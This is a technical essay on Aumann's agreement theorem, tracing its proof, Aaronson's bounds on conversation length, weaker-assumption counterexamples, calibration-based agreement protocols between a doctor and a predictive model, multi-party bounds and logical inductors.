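*Agreeing to Disagree* (Bonanno and Nehring, 1997) describes the model behind the theorem. The model has a set of states, each a complete description of how things might be, and exactly one is the true state. The shared prior P gives each state a probability. A person's partition divides the states into cells that do not overlap, and the person learns only which cell contains the true state. An event E is a set of states, and the person's posterior probability for E is P(E given that cell).

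*Common Knowledge and Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (Aaronson, 2015) gives an example in which someone is equally likely to be an old man, an old woman, a young man or a young woman. Alice learns the person's sex, and Bob learns whether the person is old or young. If the person is an old woman, Alice's cell is {old woman, young woman} and Bob's is {old woman, old man}. Alice then gives "the person is a woman" a probability of 1, and Bob gives it 1/2.

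An event E is common knowledge exactly when it holds throughout a set of states C. To build C, we start with Alice's cell, add every cell of Bob's that overlaps it, then add every cell of Alice's that overlaps the result, and continue until no new states appear. Alice knows E if E holds throughout her cell, and she knows that Bob knows E if E holds throughout every cell of Bob's that overlaps hers. Each further "knows that" requires E to hold throughout the cells added in the next step. In the example, C contains all four states, so Alice and Bob have no common knowledge about the person beyond what they started with.

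Now suppose it is common knowledge that Alice's probability for E is a and Bob's is b. The set C consists of whole cells of Alice's, and in each of them she gives E the probability a. So for each of these cells

P(E and the cell) = a × P(the cell).

Adding these equations over all her cells in C gives P(E and C) = a × P(C), so P(E given C) = a. But C also consists of whole cells of Bob's, and the same sum over his cells gives P(E given C) = b. Therefore a = b. *Probability Space & Aumann Agreement* explains the averaging step intuitively by noting that if you know your probability will be a whatever you learn next, it should already be a.

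The theorem applies when the specific probabilities are common knowledge, not just the fact that they differ. If Bob has seen the result of a coin toss and Alice has not, it is common knowledge that they disagree about the probability of heads, because hers is 1/2 and his is 0 or 1. His exact probability becomes common knowledge only when he announces it.

### Nine states and four announcements

Aumann's theorem doesn't explain how opinions become common knowledge. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis explained how in 1982. In their procedure, two people take turns announcing their current probabilities, without giving any evidence, and each revises in response to the other's announcements.

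Their example has nine equally likely states, numbered 1 to 9. The event E is {3, 4}, and the true state is 1, so E is false. The partitions are

- for Alice, {1, 2, 3}, {4, 5, 6} and {7, 8, 9};
- for Bob, {1, 2, 3, 4}, {5, 6, 7, 8} and {9}.

Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives E a probability of 1/3. Bob knows that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives E a probability of 1/2.

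They already know that they disagree. Alice can tell that Bob's cell is {1, 2, 3, 4}, so she knows that his figure is 1/2. Bob can't tell whether Alice's cell is {1, 2, 3} or {4, 5, 6}, but her figure is 1/3 in either case. The textbook *Game Theory* (2015) gives another example of known disagreement. Alice and Bob's disagreement doesn't contradict the theorem, because their figures are not common knowledge. Bob thinks the state might be 4. In state 4, Alice would think it might be 5, and in state 5 Bob's figure would be 0. Continuing this chain of possibilities extends C to all nine states.

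The table shows what each person would announce in each state, taking account of the announcements before.

| Announcement | States 1, 2, 3 | State 4 | States 5, 6 | States 7, 8, 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alice's first | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Bob's first | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Alice's second | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Bob's second | 1/3 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Since the true state is 1, the conversation goes like this:

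- Alice says 1/3. She would have said 0 in states 7, 8 and 9, so those are now publicly ruled out. Bob had already excluded them and stays at 1/2.
- Bob says 1/2. He would have said 0 in states 5 and 6, so those go too. Alice had already excluded them and stays at 1/3.
- Alice says 1/3 again. In state 4 she would have started with {4, 5, 6}, lost 5 and 6 after Bob's announcement, and said 1. So Bob can rule out state 4, which leaves him with {1, 2, 3}.
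- Bob says 1/3. Both figures are now common knowledge, and they are equal.

The listener already knew the number in each of the first two announcements. The announcements still mattered, because Bob would have learned nothing from Alice's second 1/3 if he had not announced his own number first.

The procedure always ends if there are finitely many states. Any announcement that is informative to the listener splits at least one cell of the listener's partition, and cells never rejoin, because ideal Bayesians forget nothing. A finite set of states can be split only finitely many times. Once no announcement can split a cell, the figures are common knowledge, and by Aumann's theorem they are equal.

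The same reasoning stops Alice and Bob from betting against each other. Suppose Alice offers Bob a ticket for 40 cents that pays $1 if E is true. The ticket is worth 33 cents to her and 50 cents to him, so both expect to gain. Bob learns nothing from her offer, since she would make it in every state. If he accepts, Alice learns that the state is 1, 2, 3 or 4. In state 4 she then knows that E is true and withdraws the offer. If she confirms it instead, Bob learns that the state is not 4. The ticket is then worth only 33 cents to him, so he backs out. Bonanno and Nehring describe the general result that it cannot be common knowledge that two people who care only about their average winnings both expect to profit from a bet. Paul Milgrom and Nancy Stokey developed this result into a theorem about trade.

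### Agreement is not accuracy

The conversation moved Bob closer to the truth, since E is false and his probability fell from 1/2 to 1/3. A conversation can also move people further from the truth. In an example from Bonanno and Nehring, two scientists both give a false proposition a probability of 75%. They then perform different experiments, after which one raises the probability to 86% and the other lowers it to 71%. When they exchange figures, they agree on 78%. Neither made a mistake, but the evidence happened to be misleading.

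Agreement can also leave nearly everything the two people know unused. Suppose Alice and Bob each see one random bit, and the question is whether the bits differ. Whatever Alice's bit is, Bob's is equally likely to match it or differ, so she gives a probability of 1/2. Bob says 1/2 for the same reason. Both would have said this whatever bits they saw, so they learn nothing from each other, and their agreement is common knowledge at once. If they had told each other their bits, they would have known the answer. The same happens if each has a million random bits and the question is whether the total number of 1s is odd.

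Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis showed that such cases are exceptional. If each bit has a 51% chance of being 1, Alice's probability that the bits differ is 49% if her own bit is 1 and 51% if it is 0. Announcing this probability reveals her bit, so Bob can work out whether the bits differ. But this depends on exact figures. If Alice rounds to the nearest 10%, she announces 50% either way, and Bob again learns nothing.

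Two people who start with the same probability can also learn from each other, so the figure they end up agreeing on need not be a compromise between their original opinions. Suppose a claim has a prior probability of 1/2, and Alice and Bob each perform an independent test that is right 90% of the time. If both tests are positive, both people are at 90%. When Alice announces her figure, Bob learns that her test was also positive. The odds become 9 × 9, or 81 to 1, so he moves to 98.8%, and Alice does the same once he announces his new figure.

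### How many messages they need

In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proves that two people with a shared prior can approximately agree without an impractically long conversation. He had expected that such conversations, though finite, could last longer than anyone's life, and that this would explain why honest people go on disagreeing. His result covers estimates of any quantity between 0 and 1, including the truth value of an event. Two people (ε, δ)-agree if, under their shared prior, the probability that their estimates differ by more than ε is at most δ. If they take turns announcing their estimates, they (ε, δ)-agree after at most 1/(δε²) messages.

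The proof starts from the fact that Bob's reply, averaged over the states still possible after Alice's announcement, equals the figure she announced. In the nine-state example, Alice's first announcement of 1/3 leaves six states. Bob would reply 1/2 in four of them and 0 in the other two, which averages 1/3. The two figures always match because both measure how likely E is within the same set of states. In Aaronson's illustration, Bob gives useful quantum computers a 5% chance of existing by 2050, and Alice then says 90%. She should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average and has no reason to expect it to fall between 5% and 90%, a pattern that is rare in human arguments.

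For any set of numbers with average a, the average of their squares exceeds a² by the average squared distance from a. Applying this to Bob's replies, and then averaging over everything Alice might have announced, gives

average of (Bob's new estimate)² − average of (Alice's estimate)² = average of (Bob's new estimate − Alice's estimate)².

If the two estimates still differ by more than ε with probability above δ, the right-hand side is greater than δε², so each message that leaves them in disagreement raises the average square by more than δε². In the table above, the average squares of the four rows are 2/27, 3/27, 4/27 and 4/27, and they stop increasing when the disagreement ends. Since no estimate exceeds 1, the average square cannot exceed 1, so there can be at most 1/(δε²) such increases.

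For ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1/(0.05 × 0.01), or 2,000 messages. It is the same whether each person has ten bits of private information or ten billion. By contrast, Aaronson notes that two people who each hold n bits usually have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n to approximate a randomly chosen function of all the bits. Agreement takes less communication because the two people can agree on an uninformed answer, such as the 1/2 in the example of the two random bits.

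For an event, the expected Brier score of an estimate equals the event's prior probability minus the average square. Any increase in the average square therefore improves the expected score by the same amount, so Alice and Bob can expect the conversation to make them more accurate, even though it sometimes makes them less accurate. Before anyone speaks, the expected score for an event with prior probability p is at most p(1 − p), which is never more than 1/4. Since the score cannot fall below 0, the example needs at most 500 messages instead of 2,000.

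These bounds hold on average over the prior, not in every state, so they guarantee nothing when the shared prior makes the true state extremely improbable. Aaronson conjectures that for some questions, guaranteeing agreement within ε in every state would again require a number of bits proportional to n. A later message can also reopen a disagreement, but the average square never falls, so the number of messages that leave the two Bayesians in disagreement stays within the bound even if the conversation never ends.

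Announcing an exact probability may take many digits, so Aaronson also gives a version with two-bit messages. It uses an imaginary listener, Charlie, who shares the prior and hears every message but has no private information, so Alice and Bob can both calculate his estimate. The speaker says "high" if their own estimate is more than ε/4 above Charlie's, "low" if it is more than ε/4 below, and "medium" otherwise.

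With ε = 0.2, the messages in the nine-state conversation become "high", "high", "low". Charlie's estimate starts at 2/9. Alice's is 1/3, so she says "high", which rules out states 7, 8 and 9 and raises Charlie's estimate to 1/3. Bob's is 1/2, so he also says "high", which raises Charlie's estimate to 1/2. Alice's 1/3 is now below Charlie's estimate, so she says "low", which leaves only states 1, 2 and 3. This method needs at most 3,072/(δε²) messages, or about 6.1 million in the earlier example. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant.

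He also constructs a case in which announcing exact estimates takes almost 1/ε² messages. Alice holds a row of random numbers x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on, each +1 or −1, and Bob holds a similar row y₁, y₂, y₃ and so on. The quantity they want to estimate is

1/2 + 2ε × (x₁ + x₁y₁ + y₁x₂ + x₂y₂ + …),

cut off at 0 and 1. Alice's first estimate reveals x₁. Bob knows y₁, so he can now work out x₁y₁, which moves his estimate about 2ε away from hers. His reply reveals y₁, which allows Alice to work out y₁x₂ and moves her about 2ε away from him. Each message settles one disagreement and creates another of the same size.

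If ε is one percentage point, the estimates start at 50% and move up or down about two points at a time. Such a random walk takes 625 steps on average to reach 0 or 100%. Aaronson makes the rows short enough that the estimates will probably stay between 25% and 75%, so the number of messages is proportional to 1/ε² divided by log(1/ε). Other ways of conversing might be much faster, since the best lower limit he could prove for every method is only proportional to log(1/ε) bits.

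Rohit Parikh and Paul Krasucki studied a group of N people who each talk only to certain others. They proved that everyone's estimates eventually become equal if messages can get from anyone to anyone and every link stays in use. Aaronson shows that if messages travel in a suitable order, every pair (ε, δ)-agrees after a number of messages proportional to Nd²/(δε²), where d is the largest number of links needed to get from one person to another. The d² appears because when two people disagree, some pair of neighbors on the route between them must disagree by at least 1/(2d) as much, and the bound depends on the square of this fraction.

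The bound therefore depends heavily on the shape of the network. A hundred people in a ring have d = 50, while a hundred who all talk to one central person have d = 2, so the ring's bound is 625 times larger. For all pairs to agree at the same time, we must replace δ with δ/N², which multiplies the bound by 10,000 for a hundred people.

### What the proof assumes

In 2026, the economist Scott Kominers and the company Axiom Math wrote the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. Axiom Math's *Agree to Disagree* contains the code, which the company's AxiomProver system generated and people then tidied. The averaging argument was already a complete proof, and Bonanno and Nehring printed a version of it in 1997, so Lichtenberg (2026) is wrong to report, in *Economists have been teaching an unproven proof for 50 years*, that nobody had proved the theorem before.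 Kominers claimed only that the proof relied on more structure than people had noticed. Aaronson, in *50 Years of Aumann's Agreement Theorem*, doubted that the formalization had taught anyone anything new, because economists have known for half a century that the theorem needs a common prior.

A reader of Aaronson's post correctly replied that the formal proof needs less than a common prior. Alice and Bob only have to give E the same probability conditional on C, the set of states that is common knowledge, because each half of the averaging argument uses only one person's prior. But when the two figures are common knowledge, each person's figure is their probability for E given C, so this weaker assumption is hardly different from assuming that they agree. A common prior is the substantial assumption, because it guarantees this equality for every event and every possible C. Whether rational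 people must share a prior is disputed.

The proof also assumes that the cells form a partition, which means that nobody is ever certain of a falsehood and that people know what they don't know. Bonanno and Nehring report that Dov Samet dropped the second condition. He showed that the theorem still holds if people sometimes fail to know that they don't know something, as long as whatever they know is true and they know that they know it. His version still requires that nobody is certain of a falsehood, so a reasoner who gives a falsehood probability 1 can also lose the guarantee of agreement.

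Adding up the cells can fail when there are infinitely many of them. Suppose a fair coin determines how nature picks a whole number n. After heads, n is 1 with probability 1/2, 2 with probability 1/4, 3 with probability 1/8 and so on. After tails, each particular number has probability 0, as if nature chose evenly among all of them, which finitely additive probabilities allow. Alice sees n and becomes certain of heads, whatever n is. Bob sees nothing and stays at 1/2. They share a prior and their probabilities for heads are common knowledge, yet they disagree. The theorem therefore needs countable additivity when there are infinitely many cells. The finitely additive systems that Cieśliński and colleagues recommend for self-referential sentences don't guarantee it.

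Common knowledge can be relaxed to "p-belief", which replaces knowledge with a probability of at least p. The code from Axiom Math includes a version for this case. Suppose that whenever C holds, both people give C a probability of at least p, and that their probabilities for E are a and b throughout C. Then C makes up at least a fraction p of Alice's cells that overlap it, so a is within 1 − p of P(E given C). The same holds for b, so a and b differ by at most 2(1 − p). With p = 0.95, they differ by at most 10 percentage points.

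The conversations require more assumptions than the theorem does. Alice and Bob have to be honest, and each has to know the other's partition in order to know what the other would say in every state. Aaronson justifies assuming this knowledge by including both people's mental states in the description of each state. He admits that a brain with room for n bits seems to need more than n bits to consider every state that two such brains could be in. He leaves this difficulty unresolved but points out that only a small part of what a person knows bears on any one topic.

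The proof depends less on probability than one might expect. Jonathan Cave and Michael Bacharach extended the theorem to any two people who follow the same decision rule, as long as the rule obeys the "sure thing" principle. Under this principle, a rule that recommends the same action in each of several mutually exclusive cases also recommends it to someone who knows only that one of those cases holds. *Generalising Aumann's Agreement Theorem* (2022) extends the result to quantum theory and other generalized theories of probability, provided that knowledge and conditioning are suitably defined.

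An example by Yoram Moses and Gal Nachum shows that the sure thing principle has to cover information about the other person too. Two detectives know that A, B or C committed a murder. They follow the same rule: indict the culprit if you know who it is, arrest the alphabetically first remaining suspect if you have ruled out exactly one, and otherwise arrest nobody. Columbo has ruled out C, so he plans to arrest A. Maigret has no clues and plans to arrest nobody. When Columbo announces his plan, Maigret learns that Columbo has ruled out either B or C, but he still can't rule out any suspect. Under the rule, Maigret would arrest A if he knew which of the two Columbo had ruled out, whichever it was, but he arrests nobody because he doesn't know. So the detectives go on disagreeing. Conditional probabilities can't behave this way when there are finitely many cases.

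Aumann's theorem also requires both people to calculate their posteriors exactly, which for arithmetic means being logically omniscient. It therefore doesn't apply to two mathematicians who disagree about a conjecture because neither has found the proof.

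## Getting reasoners with limited computing power to agree

Each state in Aumann's model is a way things could be, so whatever follows from the axioms holds in every state. Lederman points out in his thesis *Uncommon Knowledge* that every logical truth is common knowledge in such models, meaning that each person knows it, knows that the other knows it, and so on. If Goldbach's conjecture follows from axioms that Alice and Bob accept, both give it probability 1 before either speaks.

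We could add impossible states to the model, some in which the conjecture holds and some in which it fails. Aumann's averaging argument would still work, because it uses only the laws of probability and doesn't depend on whether a state is possible. But Alice and Bob would have to calculate exact conditional probabilities over the enlarged set of states, which people with limited computing power generally can't do.

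### Failing to notice what one knows

Lederman keeps the assumption of logical omniscience, because people who make no mistakes in logic should find it harder to disagree. He shows that they can still disagree when they share a prior and their probabilities are common knowledge. Aumann's proof needs four further assumptions that its usual statement leaves out. It must be common knowledge

- which prior the two people share;
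- that both update by conditionalization;
- that both update only on truths;
- that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it.

Lederman gives counterexamples to the theorem for weaker versions of each assumption. The last assumption matters most here, because knowing what one knows can take some thought. A later chapter of the thesis, *Agreement and Equilibrium with Minimal Introspection*, has an example with five states, three of which are enough to show the problem. If states 1, 2 and 3 are equally likely and E is true only in state 2, then Bob, who learns nothing, gives E a probability of 1/3. Alice rules out state 3 if the true state is 1 or 2, and rules out state 1 if the true state is 3. Either way, state 2 is one of the two states she has left, so she gives E a probability of 1/2. Each person's probability is the same in every state, so both probabilities are common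 knowledge even though they differ.

Nobody in this example is certain of a falsehood, but Alice has failed to think about her own state of mind. In state 1 or 2, she would have ruled out state 3. In state 3 she hasn't ruled it out, so she could conclude that the state is 3 and that E is false. Because she doesn't draw this conclusion, the sets of states she considers possible, {1, 2} and {2, 3}, overlap. They don't form a partition, so the averaging argument fails.

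A reasoner whose beliefs come from a program cannot reach some conclusions of this kind. The same chapter cites proofs by McGee and by Shin and Williamson about a reasoner whose certainties a program can list. If the reasoner is certain of every theorem of arithmetic, and whenever it is not certain of a statement it is certain that it is not, then its certainties contradict one another.

To see why, suppose that they don't. Then for every sentence A, the list contains either A or the sentence "A is not on the list". It can't contain both, because if A is on the list, arithmetic proves that it is, which refutes "A is not on the list", and the list contains no refutable sentence. A program could therefore decide whether any sentence is on the list by waiting to see which of the two appears. Since the list also contains every theorem, this program would separate the theorems from the refutable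 sentences, which no program can do.

Samet's version of Aumann's theorem doesn't need this kind of self-knowledge. It does require people to know what they know, but such a reasoner easily meets this requirement because arithmetic proves "A is on the list" for every A that is on it. The remaining obstacle is that no program can compute a coherent prior over arithmetic.

### Disagreements about errors

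A "Bayesian wannabe" is Robin Hanson's term for someone who would like to be an ideal Bayesian but lacks the computing power. In *For Bayesian Wannabes, Are Disagreements Not About Information?*, Hanson (2003) considers two wannabes with a common prior who agree that their estimates satisfy certain easily checked consistency constraints. He proves that they can agree to disagree about a quantity only if they also agree to disagree, to a similar degree, about an average error that doesn't depend on the state of the world.

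Suppose it is common knowledge that Alice gives a claim a 70% probability and Bob gives it 40%, and let C be the set of states that is common knowledge between them. By the averaging argument, if both had calculated correctly, each person's estimates would average out over C to the claim's probability given C. If that probability is 50%, Alice's estimate is on average 20 percentage points too high and Bob's is 10 points too low. Whatever the probability is, their average errors differ by 30 points.

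If Alice trusts her own calculation, she thinks Bob's estimates are on average 30 points too low, while Bob thinks they are right on average. They therefore disagree about Bob's average error by as much as they disagree about the claim. His average error is a fixed number that follows from the prior, the set C and the way Bob calculates, so evidence about the world is irrelevant to it and only further calculation would settle it. As Hanson put it on his blog, Overcoming Bias, wannabes can foresee a disagreement only if it is due to errors, and only if they also disagree about topics to which information is irrelevant.

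Hanson's theorem traces a disagreement about the world to a disagreement about a calculation. Aaronson notes that the theorem doesn't provide a procedure for reasoners with limited computing power to reach agreement about the world, even if they agree about all such calculations.

### Imitating an ideal Bayesian

To find such a procedure, Aaronson first needed a definition of success that excludes empty agreement. Two people who ignore their evidence and always answer 1/3 agree at once. But 2/3 would be just as justified, and if one of them always gave that answer instead, they would never agree, however long they talked.

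In his test, an imaginary referee with unlimited computing power sees the true state of the world and a transcript of the conversation, then guesses whether the speakers are ideal Bayesians or wannabes imitating them. The imitation succeeds if, whatever method the referee uses, the probability of answering "ideal" differs by at most ζ between the two kinds of speaker, where ζ is a small number such as 0.00001. If the referee can't tell the difference, Alice can't either, since she knows less. Whether she believes that Bob is ideal then has almost no effect on the conversation.

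Aaronson assumes that both people have two subroutines:

- One calculates the quantity they are discussing for any given state of the world.
- The other takes any information that Alice or Bob might have at the start and draws a random state from the prior conditional on that information.

Alice therefore has to be able to sample from Bob's beliefs as well as her own. Aaronson argues that people do something like this whenever they try to work out what someone else might be thinking. The sampling subroutines can be approximate, as long as making them more accurate doesn't take too much longer.

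Even with these subroutines, wannabes can't imitate the conversations from the previous section. In the version with two-bit messages, Alice says "high" if her estimate is above a certain threshold. Suppose the threshold is 50% and her exact estimate would be 50.000001%. She would need more than 10¹⁵ samples to find out which side of the threshold she is on. With fewer, she will often send the wrong message, and the referee will notice. Aaronson calls this the knife-edge problem.

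His solution is to have everyone, including the ideal Bayesians, add random noise to their messages. Alice rounds her estimate to a fine grid, adds a random amount, and announces the result. For ε = 0.1, the random amount is at most about 0.25 percentage points in either direction, and small amounts are more likely than large ones. Two nearly equal estimates now produce nearly the same distribution of messages. For instance, if a wannabe's estimate is off by 0.01 percentage points, the distribution of its next message changes by at most 5%.

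The probability of each amount of noise falls steadily to zero at the ends of the range. If all amounts were equally likely, a message near the end of the range could be fairly likely for one estimate and impossible for a nearly identical one, so a listener working out which states could have led to the message would magnify tiny errors. Ideal Bayesians who use the noisy messages still (ε, δ)-agree after at most 2/(δε²) messages, twice the earlier bound.

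Before the conversation, each wannabe builds a tree of samples. In the example with nine states, Alice knows that the state is 1, 2 or 3, so she draws K samples from {1, 2, 3}. For each sample, she draws K states that Bob would consider possible, from {1, 2, 3, 4}. For each of those, she draws K states that she would consider possible in that state, so for state 4 she draws from {4, 5, 6}. She continues until the tree has as many levels as the conversation has messages.

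When a message arrives, she uses the tree to estimate what Bob would have thought in each sampled state, and weights each state by how likely he would have been to send that message. Her new estimate is the weighted average of the quantity over the sampled states. This is consistent with Hązła and colleagues' proof that such calculations can be PSPACE-hard. Their proof covers the worst case with noiseless announcements, while Aaronson adds noise and requires success only on average over the prior.

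The method takes about Kᴿ samples for R messages. K must be very large, because if a message had a one-in-a-million chance, Alice would need about a million samples to find one state that could explain it. The total number of subroutine calls is roughly e to the power 8 ln(550/ε)/(δ³ε⁶). For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent is about 69 billion, so the number of calls has about 30 billion digits. Even for ε = δ = 1/2, Aaronson puts the number of calls above 2³⁶⁸⁶⁴.

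He stresses that the amount of computation doesn't depend on how much the two people know, and conjectures that better methods could reduce the exponent to about 1/(δε²). For ε = δ = 0.1, the exponent would still be 1,000, before any constant factor. He also expects people to do better in practice because they can probably sample states that fit what they have already heard, an ability he didn't assume.

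Aaronson concluded that computing limits are not a fundamental barrier to agreement, and that we should look for the source of disagreement in people's priors. Lederman objects that people might disagree because one of the four unstated assumptions in Aumann's proof fails, rather than because their priors differ. Aaronson's procedure also requires more computation than anyone could ever carry out, so it doesn't show that real people could agree.

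The procedure also does little for disagreements about mathematics, because Aaronson assumes that his wannabes can answer the question itself once they know the state of the world. Their difficulty is in working out what each other's messages imply. If Alice and Bob are discussing the 10¹⁰⁰th digit of pi, the answer is the same in every state, and the subroutine that calculates the quantity is assumed to return it.

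### Agreement through calibration

A newer approach requires reasoners to satisfy a form of calibration rather than imitate Bayesians. *Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) shows that this is enough for Aaronson's bound to hold.

Their example is a doctor and a predictive model that assess a new patient each day. The model was trained on data from far more patients, but the doctor notices things that are hard to enter as data, such as how a patient reacts to touch. If the question is whether the patient will recover, the model outputs a probability, the doctor replies with another, the model updates its figure, and so on until two successive figures differ by at most ε. Both then receive the patient's outcome, and the next day begins.

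Collina and colleagues require both sides to be "conversation calibrated". On the days when the doctor said 50% in a particular round and the model replied 60% in the next, for example, the patient should have recovered 60% of the time. The same must hold for every round and every pair of figures, and for the doctor's replies to the model.

An ideal Bayesian with a correct prior satisfies conversation calibration, but would also be calibrated given everything said so far. If figures are rounded to the nearest 10%, a ten-round conversation can go in 11¹⁰ (about 26 billion) different ways, too many for anyone to collect enough cases of each. Conversation calibration uses only the two latest figures, which have 121 possible combinations in each round.

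This leads to agreement by a version of Aaronson's argument about average squares. Suppose there are 100 days on which the model says 70% and the doctor then replies 50%. If the doctor is conversation calibrated, 50 of these patients recover. The model's Brier score on these days is half of 0.3² plus half of 0.7², or 0.29, and the doctor's is 0.25. The difference, 0.04, is the square of their 0.2 disagreement. The same calculation works for any pair of figures, so each reply that differs from the previous figure by more than ε lowers the squared error by more than ε² on average. The rest of the proof follows Aaronson's and gives the same limit of 1/(δε²) rounds for all but a fraction δ of the conversations.

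This also shows that longer conversations lead to more accurate predictions. Collina and colleagues prove similar bounds for other kinds of message. In each case, the two sides agree within the stated number of rounds on all but a fraction δ of days, provided there are enough days.

| What the two sides exchange | Maximum number of rounds | With ε = δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| One probability | 1/(ε²δ) | 1,000 |
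| Probabilities for d outcomes | d/(ε²δ) | 20,000 for d = 20 |
| The action each recommends | 1/(εδ) | 100 |

In the last row, the doctor only has to name a treatment. The two sides agree when each considers the other's choice at most ε worse than its own. The bound depends on ε instead of ε² because the proof tracks the expected benefit of the chosen treatment, which rises by more than ε each time the two sides disagree. The bound doesn't depend on the number of possible outcomes.

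The model's side of the conversation is easy to program. Collina and colleagues' algorithm accepts any predictor and uses that predictor's figure in the first round. In later rounds, it makes forecasts with a standard calibration method, calibrating them separately for each figure the doctor might have just given. The forecasts only have to be close to calibrated ones, so the deterministic procedure that Ji and Gu describe would be enough. If a million days were split evenly among 11 possible figures from the doctor, that procedure's bound would put the forecasts within an average of 0.7 percentage points of perfect calibration. The algorithm works whatever the doctor says, but the agreement theorem also requires the doctor to be calibrated.

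The method extends to groups. In a group of ten, one person has to be conversation calibrated with each of the other nine, who need to be conversation calibrated only with that person. If figures are rounded to 11 possible values, that person has to learn from 9 × 11 = 99 possible remarks by the others in each round. Calibrating to all nine figures at once would involve 11⁹, or about 2.4 billion, combinations.

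Unlike Aaronson's theorem, this one doesn't assume a common prior, or any prior at all. But it says nothing about a single conversation between strangers, because calibration is a property of a long record. (For ideal Bayesians who share a correct prior, Collina and colleagues do derive a bound for a single conversation, similar to Aaronson's.)

Reasoners could use the protocol for mathematics if each day brought a new sentence that some program settled by evening. This extrapolates from the theorem, and it would not work for sentences that Peano arithmetic (PA) leaves undecided, because they never produce an outcome to learn from.

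### When agreement pools information

Agreement between calibrated reasoners can be as uninformative as Alice and Bob's agreement on 1/2 in the example of the two random bits. If 30% of patients recover, a doctor and a model that both predict a 30% chance of recovery every day are conversation calibrated and agree immediately.

Some researchers have studied which priors exclude such cases. According to *Collaborative Prediction* (Collina, Gupta and colleagues, 2025), Frongillo, Neyman and Waggoner showed that agreement implies accuracy if people's information consists of "substitutes". Roughly, this means that Alice's information is worth less to someone who already has Bob's.

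Two medical tests that are each right 90% of the time are substitutes. If the prior probability is 1/2, one test result lowers the expected Brier score from 0.25 to 0.09, and adding the other lowers it only to 0.055. The two random bits are the opposite of substitutes, because either bit alone leaves the score at 0.25 and adding the other lowers it to 0.

Collina and colleagues replace this condition on the prior with a condition on the models people use to predict. Alice has a set of models that use only her data, Bob has a set that use only his, and a third set of joint models uses both. Under the "weak learning" condition, whenever some joint model predicts better than a constant, at least one of Alice's or Bob's own models also does, even if only slightly. The two random bits violate this condition if the joint models include one that compares Alice's bit with Bob's, because that model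 predicts perfectly while neither person alone can beat 1/2.

Linear models satisfy the condition. A linear function of both people's data is the sum of a function of Alice's data and a function of Bob's. If the sum predicts better than a constant prediction, it must be positively correlated with the outcome, so at least one of its two parts must be too. The person whose data determines that part can improve on the constant prediction by raising it slightly when the part is high and lowering it slightly when the part is low.

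People also have to make good use of their own data. Collina and colleagues require, for example, that over all the days on which Bob says 50% and Alice replies 60%, none of Alice's own models would have predicted the outcomes better than her 60% did. The same applies to Bob. They call this condition no "conversation swap regret", and it implies conversation calibration if the models include all constant predictions.

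Suppose Alice and Bob settle on 60% for some group of patients, and neither has a model of their own that does better on that group. Then no joint model does better either, because under the weak learning condition, if a joint model did better, one of their own models would too. So over many days, their predictions have at most the squared error of the best joint model, plus an error that becomes negligible. They never have to show each other their data, and the computation is efficient if each person can learn efficiently from their own data.

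For ideal Bayesians with any prior, this guarantees that when they agree, their estimate is at least as accurate, on average, as the best linear function of everything that both of them know. For the two random bits, the guarantee is useless, because the best linear prediction of whether the bits differ is 1/2. Alice and Bob can therefore agree and still miss a fact that follows only from combining their evidence, such as a theorem when each of them has half of the proof.

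### Many people and many questions

Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, asks how the cost grows when N people or AI systems have to agree on M questions and start with different priors. The proposed procedure needs a number of messages proportional to at most

MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the largest number of states that any of the questions involves. Doubling the number of participants multiplies the second term by 128, and doubling the number of questions multiplies it by 8.

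For two participants and one question, the bound is proportional to D + 1/(ε²δ²). With ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000. D is about a million if the state consists of 20 yes-or-no facts, and about 2 × 10⁹⁰ if it consists of 300. Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the number of states, because he assumes a common prior.

Participants in Nayebi's procedure must find a common prior as well as update on evidence, because updating alone may not bring them to agreement. Two people with no private information learn nothing about the world from each other's messages, so if their priors differ, they can agree only if at least one of them changes their prior.

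Nayebi also proves lower bounds showing that every procedure needs an exponential amount of communication if the number of questions or participants is itself exponential. When the questions are unrelated, for example, each one needs some communication of its own. For participants with limited computing power who send noisy messages, Nayebi's procedure still works with high probability, but the resources it needs grow exponentially with the number of states, participants and questions. These results count against a system that tries to bring everyone to agreement on everything, but they don't show that two people with similar priors would find it hard to agree on one question.

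### Two logical inductors

Unlike the systems these procedures start from, a logical inductor can assign probabilities to unproved sentences of arithmetic, so we can ask whether two logical inductors would agree.

If two people run Garrabrant and colleagues' algorithm on the same list of theorems, they get the same prices every day, because the algorithm uses no randomness. If one is on day 100 and the other on day 200, the first can reach the same prices by running the algorithm for another 100 days. It is less clear what happens with two different logical inductors, such as two versions of the algorithm that list the traders in different orders.

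Garrabrant and colleagues' theorems partly answer this question. If both inductors receive every theorem of PA, their prices for any provable or refutable sentence converge to the same value. They can also come to agree before the proofs arrive, both on sequences of theorems that a program can generate in polynomial time and on distant digits of pi that look random to the traders in both markets. But the theorems don't limit how long agreement takes, and an inductor can set any prices for a finite number of days and still meet the criterion, so the two can disagree completely for any finite time.

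On sentences that PA leaves undecided, two inductors can disagree forever. The following argument is an inference from the definition of a logical inductor, not a published theorem. Let B be the sentence "PA is consistent", and let P be the prices of some logical inductor. We define new prices Q by giving nine times as much weight to the cases in which B is true:

Q(A) = (9P(A and B) + P(A and not-B)) / (9P(B) + P(not-B)).

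If P(B) converges to 50%, Q(B) converges to 90%. On provable and refutable sentences, P and Q have the same limits.

To see that Q is also a logical inductor, suppose a trader buys a share of A at Q's price, q. Another trader can copy this purchase at P's prices by buying nine shares of "A and B" and one share of "A and not-B", and selling 9q shares of B and q shares of not-B. By the formula for Q, the whole package costs nothing. If B is true, the package gains or loses nine times as much as the original purchase, and if B is false, it gains or loses the same amount. So if a trader could exploit Q, its copy could exploit P, which is impossible because P is a logical inductor. (On early days, when P's prices may be incoherent, the formula can give a price above $1 and needs a cap, like the one that Garrabrant and colleagues use for conditional probabilities.)

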